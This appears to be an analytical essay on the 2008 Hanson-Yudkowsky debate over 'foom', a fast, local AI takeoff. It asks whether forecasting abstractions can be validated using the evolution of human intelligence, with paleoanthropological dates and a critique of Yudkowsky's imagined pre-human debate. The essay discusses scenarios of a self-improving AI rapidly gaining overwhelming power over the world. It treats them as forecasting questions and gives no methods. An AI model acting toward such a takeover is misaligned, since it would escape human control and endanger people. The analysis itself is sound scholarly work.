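# Can concepts about a future transition be validated before it happens? The arrival of human intelligence as a test case

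## The question and its historical case

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rest mostly on general concepts, such as economic growth, feedback or the search for better designs, which forecasters apply to an event that has not happened yet. Someone who predicts a harvest from spring rainfall can check the method against past harvests, but there are no earlier arrivals of AI against which to check a concept that implies AI will transform the world economy. The only direct test of the concept is the change itself, and by then the forecast is no longer needed.

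A forecaster may still be able to test the concept indirectly, by asking whether it would have predicted an earlier change of similar size from what an observer could have known beforehand. The arrival of human intelligence is an obvious case. It left a record, though a patchy one, and it served as such a test in a public argument about AI in 2008.

### The debate of 2008

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky used their shared blog to argue about how AI would arrive. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who then worked at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

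Hanson began on 12 November with a business plan for an imaginary company, UberTool, which wants money to develop a set of tools that help to improve one another. It will keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Over the next few days he offered a real case that resembled UberTool. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and in 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding, and it dispersed without displacing much. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should do better. Yudkowsky asked in return how Engelbart's case differed from the two earlier successful takeovers of the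 world, and added that he did not mean farming or industry.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on more than this exchange suggests. On 18 November Hanson listed their points of agreement: machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, it would more likely than not appear within a century, and long-term trends are only a weak guide to the future. Neither claimed to know the decade in which it would appear. Hanson thought they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

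*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the debate, "foom" means a takeoff that is very fast and local, so that it happens inside one system while the rest of the world stays roughly the same. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate from some fifteen years later, quotes Yudkowsky's definition, in which "fast" means weeks or hours and the resulting AI can deliver in a short time technology that would take humans decades. He had in mind an AI good enough at designing AI to redesign itself, so that each improvement helps with the next.

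On 10 December, Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as growth in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, within roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right, except perhaps for the tail end. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, and then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular nanotechnology. A day later he wrote that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years.

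Hanson thought the first machine intelligence was somewhat more likely to be an emulation, software that copies a particular human brain from a scan, and he guessed that this would take two to six decades. He projected from earlier speedups in economic growth that the next one would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month, though he saw a 25 to 50 percent chance that the pattern would not roughly continue. Both men expected drastic change, but they disagreed about whether it would happen in one machine or across a whole economy of machines and their owners trading with one another.

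Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this because they trusted different general concepts. Hanson relied on those of growth economics, and Yudkowsky on those he had worked out himself around the idea of optimization. This difference also affected what each man counted as a *transition*, a change after which the main process producing new complexity or growth is different or much faster. Hanson listed four past transitions because growth sped up at each: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought that counting farming set the standard too low. Animal brains before humans did not impress him much either, since whatever a cat learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. He compared a self-improving AI with the origins of life and of human minds.

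The arrival of humans is the only event on both lists. When Hanson asked that concepts about AI first be validated on known cases, Yudkowsky answered with an imagined debate set just before humans changed the world.

### What happened, and when

The dates are less settled than the round numbers of 2008 suggest, and several have moved since.

*The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) dates the organism from which all living cells descend to about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. The estimate uses genes that had already duplicated before this ancestor lived. Each later split between lineages appears twice in such a gene's family tree, so each fossil date can constrain the tree in two places. In the paper's reconstruction, the ancestor had around 2,600 proteins, much like a modern bacterium, and lived among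 other organisms, so life must have begun earlier. Genetic and geological dates this far back do not always agree. According to *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025), some genetic estimates place oxygen-producing photosynthesis at 3.5 to 3.2 billion years ago, while most of the geological evidence places it at 3.2 to 2.8 billion.

Hanson put the first animal brains at about 600 million years ago. The next relevant date is the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages, and expert estimates of it differ by millions of years. A molecular clock converts the number of genetic differences between two species into years by assuming a rate of change. If the assumed rate is too fast, the estimated date is too recent. This is a risk with apes because their long generations slow the rate of genetic change.

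Textbooks have commonly dated the split between humans and chimpanzees to 4 to 6 million years ago. In *Parting ways* (2026), d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues gathered 202 estimates published between 1967 and 2023, which range from 1.3 to 14 million years. When they pooled the estimates from whole genomes, leaving out any too recent to fit the most widely accepted early fossils, they obtained 8.0 million years, with a range of about 7.3 to 8.7 million. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, which does not overlap with the pooled range. Part of the disagreement concerns *Sahelanthropus*, a fossil ape from Chad between 7.1 and 7.3 million years old. If it belongs on either the human or the chimpanzee side of the split, the younger dates cannot be right, but its place is disputed. The order of the later events is the same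 whichever date is right.

The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old (Key 2026, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*). The Oldowan, a tradition of sharp flakes struck from a stone core, appears by about 2.9 million years ago. The oldest tool found is unlikely to be the first one made, and Key's statistical extrapolation from the known sites puts the first deliberate flaking closer to 3.9 million years ago. Toolmaking was also more than an occasional accident. According to *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* (2025), hominins (the species on the human side of the split) left tools at Namorotukunan in Kenya, in layers dated from 2.75 to 2.44 million years ago. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (2025) finds no break in the African record as a whole between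 3.3 and 1.5 million years ago.

For much of this time the toolmakers had small brains. The australopithecines, the ape-like hominins from which our genus descends, had a brain volume of about 450 cubic centimetres, close to that of a living great ape, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (2024). This was ordinary for their body size. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* (2026) places them on the line that relates brain size to body size in other primates, and dates the start of the steep upturn to the genus *Homo*, around 2.5 million years ago. A model cited in *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* (2025) puts the change of trend at 2.1 million years ago. The same review gives brain volumes of 500 to 750 cubic centimetres for *Homo habilis*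 and similar early species, 900 to 1,150 for most populations of *Homo erectus* and about 1,350 for *Homo sapiens*.

In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) separated increases in brain size within species from differences between species. They found that most of the increase happened within species, rather than as a step up with each new species, and that it was faster in more recent lineages.

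*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, according to *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative*. Hanson's round figures are precise enough for dating farming and industry.

| Event | Years before the present | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | more than about 4.2 billion | Moody and colleagues |
| First animal brains | about 600 million | Hanson and Yudkowsky |
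| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | about 8.0 million, or 5.5 to 6.3 million | d’Oliveira Coelho and colleagues; *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* |
| Earliest known stone tools | about 3.3 million | Key |
| Upturn in hominin brain size | about 2.5 to 2.1 million | *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*; *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* |
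| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | *The Energy Dissipation Model of the Evolutionary Imperative* |
| Farming | about 10,000 | Hanson and Yudkowsky |
| Industry | about 200 | Hanson and Yudkowsky |

### Four things that "arrival" can mean

The table has no line labeled "arrival of human intelligence", and it is not clear where one would go, because the phrase can refer to a large brain, language, cumulative culture or human dominance of the planet.

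The brain is the easiest trait to date, because skulls survive. *Through Time and Across Traits* (2026) lists brain volume, technology and foraging range among the few human traits that researchers can plot against time with usable resolution. There is no accepted measure of how early humans cooperated. Even for the brain, the date depends on whether researchers choose the start of the upturn, more than two million years ago, or the much later point when brains reached roughly their modern size.

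Language leaves no fossils, and the indirect evidence about when it began is mixed. Key notes that the frontal lobe, which contains an area closely tied to speech, developed new features in *Homo erectus* some time after 1.7 million years ago. He also cites experiments in which people learned to make stone tools more successfully when a teacher could talk to them. Hand-axes, which first appear about 1.75 million years ago and are harder to make than Oldowan flakes, may therefore have required some form of language. But firm signs of the kind of culture that seems to need complex language appear more than a million years later, and Key leaves the question open.

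That kind of culture is cumulative, meaning that learned skills build up over generations until they exceed what any one individual could invent. Archaeologists infer from the growing complexity of stone tools that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. It does not simply follow from brain size. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until some 50,000 years ago, had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, no bigger than an australopithecine's, but could make sophisticated tools.

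Human dominance can be dated only once it is defined. If the measure is a jump in the growth of population and output, the candidates are farming, 10,000 years ago, and industry, 200 years ago. Yudkowsky used a different measure when he wrote that the first self-copying molecule took over the world. He meant that the later course of events came to depend on that molecule and no other, though he granted that the Earth's crust far outweighs everything alive. By this standard, human dominance would date from whenever the outcome was settled, perhaps long before the first farm, and no physical evidence marks that moment.

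Hanson and Yudkowsky may have meant different things by the human transition. Hanson dated it to about two million years ago, which fits the growth of the brain. Yudkowsky wrote in a June 2008 post that a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can work out how to build what the other builds, and neither adds to a growing stock of designs. Humans do both, he wrote, through skills they pass on in language and writing. This is much closer to cumulative culture, and he said it happened "very recently".

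The choice of event matters because it sets the cut-off date for *pre-transition evidence*, which is everything an observer could have known before that date. An observer 2.6 million years ago, asked whether hominin brains would triple in size, would have had evidence that included some 700,000 years of stone tools and a primate with a brain of about the expected size for its body. An observer 12,000 years ago, asked whether humans would come to dominate the planet, could have known that the brains had already tripled, and that people had been making complex tools for hundreds of thousands of years and using fire for even longer. Whether the transition was predictable is therefore a different question for each observer, and the answer could well be no for the first and yes for the second.

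## What an abstraction is and how one can be checked

On 18 November 2008 Yudkowsky criticized what he called "surface" reasoning, in which someone extends a pattern past a change in its causes. He trusted "deep" reasoning about the causes more. His example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power. Human engineers thinking at human speed produce that trend, so he expected progress to speed up if minds a million times faster took over the engineering.

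Hanson thought "deep" and "surface" were the wrong terms. He replied the next day in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", one of the posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky.

### Hanson's hammer

An *abstraction*, as Hanson used the word, leaves out some details of a thing to emphasize others. Which details to leave out depends on what one wants to know. To calculate the energy a hammer delivers, one needs its length, the mass of its head and the share of energy it loses in recoil. How hard it is to carry in a tool kit depends on its volume and mass. Its texture and color matter if it will hang on a wall as decoration. To predict when powered hammers will displace it, one compares the cost and weight of the two tools and the effort needed to use each.

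Suppose a hammer and a mask have a similar texture and color. Hanson would call this a mere surface analogy if the purpose were to work out how hard the hammer is to carry, because texture and color don't help with that. But the same analogy is deep enough for choosing wall art, since texture and color matter there. Hanson concluded that one should ask whether an abstraction suits the purpose at hand.

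He granted that the creation of machine minds will differ in detail from everything before it. But people use abstractions to apply what they learned from one thing to a different one. He claimed that research on innovation and economic growth supplies suitable abstractions for AI, and that in those terms the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar to the arrival of AI.

The hammer is an easy case because people have used hammers long enough to know which features matter for which purpose. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which features of AI matter.

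### Yudkowsky's boundary

Yudkowsky's *Whence Your Abstractions?* describes an abstraction as a boundary around things we should group together when making predictions. On this view, the choice of boundary determines much of the prediction. Someone who groups self-improving AI with human brains, farming and industry has nearly assumed that it will develop as they did.

People can draw such a boundary by noticing a likeness or by reasoning about causes. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the death of Socrates, who drank hemlock. We can predict his death from the fact that he is human and other humans have died from hemlock. We can also predict it from his biochemistry, since coniine, the poison in hemlock, will disrupt the junctions between his nerves and muscles. A chemist who knows how organic molecules behave could make the second prediction without ever having seen a poisoning. This is a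 *causal model*, a prediction based on how a thing's parts are known to behave rather than on its likeness to other things.

Both methods give the right answer for Socrates, but judging by likeness fails when the case is unfamiliar. If a newly discovered plant is unlike anything people have eaten, they can't tell from likeness whether it is deadly, but a chemist who found coniine in it could.

One reader complained that Yudkowsky's contrast was unfair because it gave one method the knowledge of a five-year-old and the other that of a college graduate. The reader thought the real problem was how well one understands the underlying mechanics. This is a good objection. The chemist does better because biochemistry exists, and in 2008 nobody had a comparable science of self-improving AI.

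Yudkowsky also argued that Hanson's method needs causal reasoning to get started. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either, but it would be very awkward to fit in a tool kit. Anyone who pictures packing it can see that shape matters too. If Yudkowsky is right, we need some idea of what causes what to judge whether an abstraction suits its purpose.

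He made the same point about the origin of life. Nobody could have predicted its consequences by comparing it with an earlier event, because nothing similar had ever happened. But the atoms still behaved like all other atoms, so a model at the level of atoms could have worked in principle. He added the condition that the new thing must consist of "sufficiently similar parts put together in a new structure".

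Causal modeling also relies on similarity, since the chemist has to assume that the molecules in Socrates behave like those in the laboratory. Hanson was therefore right to reply that comparison and causal modeling are both ways of reasoning with abstractions. A causal model has the advantage of requiring similarity only between parts, and there may be millions of known examples of a part when there are few or none of the whole.

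### The argument for using only validated abstractions

On 3 December Hanson put his demand in general terms. If a physicist explained the vast voids in the distant universe by proposing a new kind of matter, he wrote, the physicist should first ask where one could find or make that matter nearby. *Validation*, or vetting, means checking an abstraction against cases other than the one on which it will be used. Hanson called this a lower standard than "verifying" an abstraction. His argument, drawn together from several posts, runs as follows:

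1. People can easily invent new abstractions, and most of them are useless.
2. The way to find out which are useful is to try them on things we know well.
3. We know little about advanced AI.
4. An abstraction that has worked on well-known things deserves trust on a little-known thing that is like them in the relevant respects.
5. Researchers have spent decades testing the abstractions of growth economics on systems that are like advanced AI in the relevant respects. They have not tested Yudkowsky's.
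6. Therefore growth economics is the better guide to advanced AI.

Neither man disputed premise 3 in 2008. Premise 1 is also hard to deny, and Hanson later gave everyday evidence for it in *Vet Abstractions*. He wrote that new graduates are near their lifetime peak at writing abstract essays, and that they overestimate how productive their abstractions will make them at work. A few years later they are far more productive, mostly because they have learned details.

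Premise 2 holds if tests of a model's parts count. Otherwise it would rule out the calculations engineers used to plot the course of the first moon rocket before anyone had launched one. Those calculations relied on laws of motion that physicists had tested many times on other things. Yudkowsky's causal models could therefore meet Hanson's demand too, if he can point to tests of their parts.

A commenter on *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* complained that Yudkowsky's side of later debates about AI came down to "Trust me". The post's author replied that skeptics can check his deep knowledge, which is supposed to be a compressed causal explanation of why certain past hypotheses succeeded. They can identify those hypotheses, try to derive them again from the explanation, and see whether it also rules out a good share of the possible answers to other problems. The author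 admitted that this would take a lot of work. It would also be a form of vetting, so this defense of Yudkowsky accepts much of what Hanson asked for.

Premise 4 is weaker, because it depends on what makes a past case "like" the new one. Hanson wrote that economists had tested their abstractions on systems like Yudkowsky's self-improving AI, "at least in terms of these abstractions". That qualification could make the argument circular, because each man's abstraction determines which past cases count as tests of it. For example, Hanson's list of growth speedups groups farming with self-improving AI, but Yudkowsky's list does not. Another reader of Yudkowsky remarked that his "optimization process" was as broad a category as Hanson's.

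We can avoid this circularity by looking for a similarity that we didn't use to form the groups. Suppose we sort hammers by length and head mass, and then find that hammers in the same group also drive nails to the same depth. Since we didn't sort by depth, this is evidence that the grouping is useful. Hanson chose his transitions because growth sped up at each one, so the speedups alone are not evidence that the transitions belong together. If the speedups also turned out to be similar in size, that would be some evidence.

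Even if past cases really are alike, the next one might not resemble them. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that there is a trend in Hanson's growth figures but asks what rule of inference justifies extending it. In 2008 Yudkowsky had asked whether the causes of the earlier transitions were still operating. If they are, there is some reason to expect the trend to continue. But deciding whether they are takes judgment, and economists cannot settle the question by showing how well their models fitted the past.

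### What economists had tested

Hanson wrote in November that thousands of researchers had vetted the abstractions of growth economics, and in December that hundreds had worked on them full-time. The number of researchers matters less than what they checked. A reader of *Vet Abstractions* pointed out that respected scholars got most of medicine wrong before the twentieth century and most of physics wrong before the seventeenth.

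Yudkowsky examined some work on *endogenous growth*, the branch of economics that tries to explain improvements in productivity instead of taking them as given. In one influential theory, people create ideas by combining old ones. If they combine three at a time, a stock of *N* ideas allows *N*!/(3!(*N* − 3)!) combinations, or 161,700 when *N* is 100. The theory depends on only one consequence of this formula, that there are far more possible ideas than people to explore them. Data that fit the theory support this consequence, but they would equally support any other theory that shared it, so they don't show that ideas come from combining old ones in threes. Yudkowsky thought this might do no harm in a model of an ordinary economy, but it could matter a great deal for predicting what happens once research becomes much cheaper.

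Hanson had built a model of growth with machine intelligence from one of the simplest standard assumptions, that productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky objected that it left out minds that think faster than humans. He asked how many new assumptions a model could add before it no longer counted as vetted, and whether Hanson could state his criterion. Hanson answered that the simplest standard models have a single quantity of labor, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed of thought. Yudkowsky replied that managers of software projects know that a hundred times as many programmers do not achieve what the original team would in a hundred times as many years. Hanson then agreed that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number.

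He never gave a sharp criterion for vetting. He said that it is a matter of degree, and that confidence in an abstraction should depend on how far a given use is from the uses people have tested. This is sensible, but it weakens premise 5. Economists tested their models on economies in which all the workers thought at roughly the same speed. Their results are little evidence about an economy in which some workers think a thousand times faster, unless faster thinking has much the same effect as extra workers.

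### Four grades of validation

In *Vet Abstractions* Hanson listed several ways to check an abstraction:

- Look for examples and test which of its claims apply to them.
- Look for patterns in examples and see which abstractions fit.
- If it is supposed to satisfy a symmetry, check the claims and examples for that symmetry.
- If one abstraction subsumes another, apply both and compare.
- Check the inferences and examples of related abstractions against one another.

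He added that "there is no general answer", since academic fields have their own tests, and he did not rank the methods. But ranking them is useful because a wrong abstraction can pass some checks much more easily than others. From weakest to strongest, the checks are internal consistency, fit to known cases, correct prediction of new cases of the same kind, and correct prediction of a new kind of case.

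Suppose, for example, that we want to predict how many seconds a pendulum takes to swing there and back, and we decide to ignore everything about it except its length. One rule is that the time is twice the square root of the length in meters. Another rule, from a straight line drawn through two measurements, is that the time is two-thirds of a second plus four-thirds of a second for every meter of length. We could also use a causal model, in which gravity pulls the weight back toward the middle. For small swings this gives a time of 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the length and *g* the strength of gravity.

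| Pendulum | Actual time | Square-root rule | Straight-line rule | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m, on Earth | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 m, on Earth | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 4 m, on Earth | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 6.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 1 m, on the Moon | 4.9 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 4.9 s |

**Internal consistency.** All three rules pass, including the two that later fail. A rule would fail if it implied that making a pendulum four times as long doubles the time it takes to swing, but making it sixteen times as long only triples it. Sixteen times as long is quadrupling twice, so the time should double twice, to four times the original. Hanson used a check of this sort in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview. In a survey, AI researchers' estimates of the time until most people lose their jobs were roughly twice as long as their estimates of the time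 until computers can do almost everything. Hanson thought the two should nearly match, because computers that can do everything more cheaply will get the work. The gap shows that something is wrong with the answers, but not which to believe.

**Fit to known cases.** Both rules match the two shorter pendulums on Earth exactly, but matching them is easy if their inventor already knew the times. Moore's law has the same problem. Yudkowsky noted that one can describe the growth of computing power as a function of time, of money invested, or of the work of researchers who think at a certain speed. All three descriptions fit the historical record, but they give different predictions for what would happen if the researchers themselves ran on the latest chips.

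**New cases of the same kind.** The straight-line rule fails on the four-meter pendulum, where its prediction is off by two seconds. The square-root rule passes, and it would keep passing for ordinary pendulums almost anywhere on Earth.

The square-root rule fails badly on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong as on Earth. Gravity had hardly varied in the earlier tests, so more tests of the same sort would not have exposed the mistake. We could have predicted the right time in advance with the causal model, because physicists can work out the Moon's gravity from its mass and size.

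Someone who had never heard of gravity would have counted the pendulum on the Moon as one more pendulum. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI was likewise one more transition like farming and industry. If it is, a good record on earlier transitions is the right kind of evidence, and growth economics may have one. Yudkowsky thought AI would change the minds doing the work, which had stayed roughly constant throughout the history of economic growth. If he was right, a forecaster needs an abstraction that has already predicted a new kind of case, or a causal model whose parts have passed many tests, as the parts of the pendulum model have. In 2008, Yudkowsky's account of optimization had no comparable record, as Hanson complained.

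## The argument from an imagined debate before humans

On 23 November 2008, four days after Hanson's post about the hammer, Yudkowsky published a dialogue called *Surprised by Brains*. Its two characters have watched the history of the universe but have never seen an intelligence, including their own. They argue about newly evolved creatures called humans, who make hand-axes and have just begun to talk. The Believer expects these creatures to change the world. The Skeptic asks what past experience supports that.

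Natural selection needs hundreds of thousands of years to produce a new complex adaptation, such as an eye, with many parts that work together. The Believer thinks that brains will soon produce complex machinery much faster, because creatures with language can build on one another's ideas. The Skeptic takes him to mean that brains might be 50 percent faster than evolution, and replies that they will then need another eight billion years to catch up, by which time the Sun will have swollen. The figure makes sense if evolution has a head start of about four billion years, since brains would gain only half a year on it each year. But the Believer means about a thousand times faster. At that rate, brains would catch up in about four million years and would design whole machines in centuries.

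### What the Skeptic had observed

The Skeptic's best point is that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years and nothing of this kind has happened. That is a lot of evidence about ordinary brains, but much weaker evidence about the brains of animals that can pass on what they learn and add to it, because there have been almost none to observe.

The Skeptic also says there has to be a law of diminishing returns, with each improvement in brains bringing less than the last. He has little to base this on except that natural selection took millions of years to find good designs and that hominids have so far produced nothing to compare with a dividing cell. The Believer answers that hominid brains have kept growing, which would be odd if larger brains were hardly worth having. The Skeptic replies that they grew through sexual selection, because hominids with bigger brains attracted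 more mates. The fossils fit both explanations, and neither observer offers a way to choose between them.

Next the Skeptic asks how brains could build anything without ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins. All the complex machinery he knows of came from cells that had them. He pictures humans running around the plains in highly optimized patterns until they get tired and fall over. The Believer replies that the first living things had no ribosomes either, and that brains will "think of a way". He could have given a better answer by pointing out that birds already built nests and beavers built dams. These structures were less complex than a cell, but the animals made them from materials other than their own tissue.

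The Skeptic's last main argument is about chimpanzees. They split from hominids only a few million years earlier and share 95 percent of their genome, so he expects them to be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. He is right about the genetic likeness, but he has no evidence that ability rises in proportion to shared genes. A small difference in parts can make a large difference in performance, as when a car is missing its fuel pump.

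The Skeptic adds that hominids would trade with chimpanzees even if chimpanzees were worse at everything. Under the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous, both sides can gain if each concentrates on what it does best relative to the other. The Believer says that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than the chimpanzee's help is worth. If so, the principle doesn't apply, because it assumes that the gains from trade outweigh the effort of trading.

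### How slow the Believer's guesses were

Yudkowsky made the Believer's numerical predictions too conservative as well. After a speech about having the courage to sound ridiculous, the Believer predicts that in a billion years, more highly evolved brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

| The Believer's guess | What happened |
|---|---|
| Brains will design whole machines in centuries | Engelbart's team went from a written proposal to a working computer system in six years |
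| In a billion years, brains will design a thousand-part machine in a decade | Engineers were doing this less than two million years after the first hand-axes |
| At least a million years will pass between the first exact, lasting way to store information and machines as complicated as cells | Writing is about 5,000 years old, and whether any machine yet matches a cell is arguable |
| In ten or twenty million years, nobody will be able to doubt the change | It was beyond doubt less than two million years after the first hand-axes |

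The Believer's willingness to sound absurd kept him from ruling out the truth, and he was right that brains would be much faster than evolution. But his guess of a billion years was still too long by a factor of more than 500.

One commenter suggested that observers like these might also worry about the wrong things. He imagined two worms discussing future intelligent life. One fears that these beings will want all the dead leaves. The other is sure that anyone so clever will understand how dead leaves feed the soil and will leave them alone.

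The Believer also can't explain how brains could be so fast. When the Skeptic demands one reason, he answers "abstraction". He means that a brain can look at a few designs and work out what many untested ones would do, whereas evolution has to build organisms and let them live or die. Someone who has seen a thin branch snap under a child's weight doesn't need to test a similar one with an adult. The Believer's answer is reasonable in hindsight, but when the Skeptic asks how brains abstract, he can only say that they look at the possibilities and leap.

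Readers disagreed about whether even this set brains apart. One argued that natural selection had narrowed its own search long before large brains existed. For example, animals with matching left and right sides have legs in pairs, so evolution does not have to test centipedes with an odd number of legs. Another replied that such centipedes keep appearing and failing, which is different from knowing in advance that they will fail.

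A third reader pointed to August Kekulé, the chemist who is said to have dreamed of a snake biting its tail and woken with the ring structure of benzene. Nobody could explain how his mind did this, but it worked, which is a fair defense of trusting minds before we understand them. It would not have helped the Believer, who was arguing before humans existed and had no such example to cite.

### The first replicator as a precedent

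The Skeptic objects that nothing like this has happened before. The Believer replies that it has happened once, with the first replicator, the molecule whose copies gave rise to all life. Yudkowsky had described that event in *The First World Takeover*, four days before the dialogue.

For nine billion years, he wrote, the universe contained no cumulative search for better designs. A star that burned longer than its neighbors did not pass on whatever made it last to later stars. Anything very improbable could appear only by luck. To find something with "40 bits" of design, an observer would have to look through 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, objects.

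The replicator changed this. If it had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself, an observer looking at objects at random would become ten billion times more likely to find one. Yudkowsky thought the copying errors mattered much more. Some faulty copies were better at copying themselves, so they became more common, and their own errors produced even better copies.

Yudkowsky did not claim he would have foreseen the result. He thought he might have expected the molecule to fill its tidal pool and stop there. He wrote that the idea of a squirrel would have seemed insane to an observer who had seen only stars and rocks.

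Hanson accepted this history, though he suspected life began before the Earth did. Another reader objected that lifeless things search too, since water running off a mountain finds short routes to the sea. But a river's route is not passed on to other rivers, so this search is not cumulative in the sense Yudkowsky meant.

The replicator is therefore an example of a change that no earlier trend would have revealed. But it supports the Believer's case only weakly, because he could have cited it just as well to argue that any new thing, such as the first snail shell, would transform the planet.

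### Whether the dialogue refutes the Skeptic's rule

Yudkowsky's dialogue suggests an argument that he did not spell out. Suppose someone rejects every claim about a new process unless past cases support it. Before humans existed, this rule would have led them to reject the Believer's main claim, which was true, and before life began, to reject the possibility of a squirrel. The rule therefore fails when a new process takes over. If AI will be such a process, a lack of past cases is no reason to reject Yudkowsky's predictions about it.

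Some people do reason like the Skeptic. When the debate came out as a book, a writer at Econlib (2013) dismissed the idea of a mind that makes itself ever smarter, partly because "Observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination." The writer was also surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible.

Hanson is a poor match for the Skeptic. He wanted forecasters to use tested concepts, but he thought those concepts implied an enormous change. A reader of *The First World Takeover* made this point before Yudkowsky published the dialogue. The reader wrote that nothing known before life began would have suggested the replicator, but that Hanson already expected a change as large as the one Yudkowsky predicted, through the emulation of human brains. If Hanson's expectation is sound, he is not in the position of someone surprised by the first replicator.

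The Skeptic does not follow his own rule very well, either. No past cases supported his claim that chimpanzees would be 95 percent as capable, and nests and dams were evidence against his argument about ribosomes. A more careful observer would have dropped both, but would probably still have doubted the Believer because of the hundreds of millions of years of ordinary brains. So the argument doesn't depend on the Skeptic's mistakes.

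A bigger problem is that Yudkowsky already knew the outcome when he wrote the dialogue. When a reader asked how it was not a surface analogy, he answered, "It is. If it proved anything, the debate would have just ended." He had warned against such analogies that June in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*. Hanson had replied there that noticing similarities is a great tool, and that a likeness one person finds superficial may reflect a shared cause that another understands.

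Yudkowsky said he had chosen this analogy carefully, using knowledge from outside it, and that the arrival of AI would not be like the arrival of humans. He wanted to counter *absurdity bias*, the tendency to dismiss a claim because it sounds absurd. This is a legitimate use of an analogy. As a commenter on *Failure by Analogy* put it, analogies are great for generating guesses, but checking a guess takes different work.

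His choice of scene also makes the Believer's job easier. The observers meet when humans already exist, and one reader noted that this helps the Believer a great deal in predicting that change is near. Earlier observers would not have known which animal to watch, or when. The two characters also know about genes and comparative advantage, which humans discovered. Another reader found the mention of Ricardo grating. It is also a substantive problem, because the observers are borrowing ideas from the intelligence whose effects they are trying to predict.

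Even without these advantages, the dialogue would not show how often someone like the Believer is right. One reader called it a brilliant parable about possibility but said it had no bearing on probability. Someone could have given much of the Believer's speech about elephants or dolphins, which have large, folded brains and call to one another.

Suppose a hundred lineages had at some point looked as promising as early hominids did, and only one went on to transform the planet. The Believer's speech, if given about each of them, would have been wrong ninety-nine times. A reasonable observer would have given each lineage, including ours, about a 1 percent chance. The later success of humans would not show that this estimate was careless, but it would count heavily against an estimate of one in a billion.

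The figure of a hundred is invented, and finding a real one would require a close look at other lineages. Whatever the figure, the human case counts only against treating unprecedented claims as practically impossible. The Skeptic could accept this and still think most such claims are false.

### Why chimpanzees fell behind

In the comments, Hanson addressed the Skeptic's question about chimpanzees. Useful genetic changes rarely pass between species, he wrote, so when early humans stumbled on improvements to the brain, chimpanzees had no way to get them. The improvements could spread only as humans spread. Humans, however, also pick up innovations by imitating and talking to one another. Differences in language and culture slow this down, but enough information leaks out to limit the lead of whoever has an innovation first. Hanson asked what would stop such leaks in the future.

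A week earlier Hanson had listed conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, in a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while success was much less lopsided when farming and industry arrived. He thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily by then. Yudkowsky agreed that everything on the list mattered and added several items, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work. He thought such factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson was not sure he understood the term and did not see why an AI's early gains should build on one another more than those of a human team with good tools.

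Hanson's point about species explains why chimpanzees could not copy the human brain, but not why they made no similar improvements of their own. The next day, Yudkowsky guessed that in the human line one change had led to another. Understanding others led to better self-understanding, which made language possible. Language brought politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals, and then people began to prefer witty mates. On his account, this series never started in chimpanzees. He called the guess unoriginal and noted that he had a sample of one. He also thought it would be very hard to predict what sort of change starts such a series, which the observers in the dialogue would have needed to predict.

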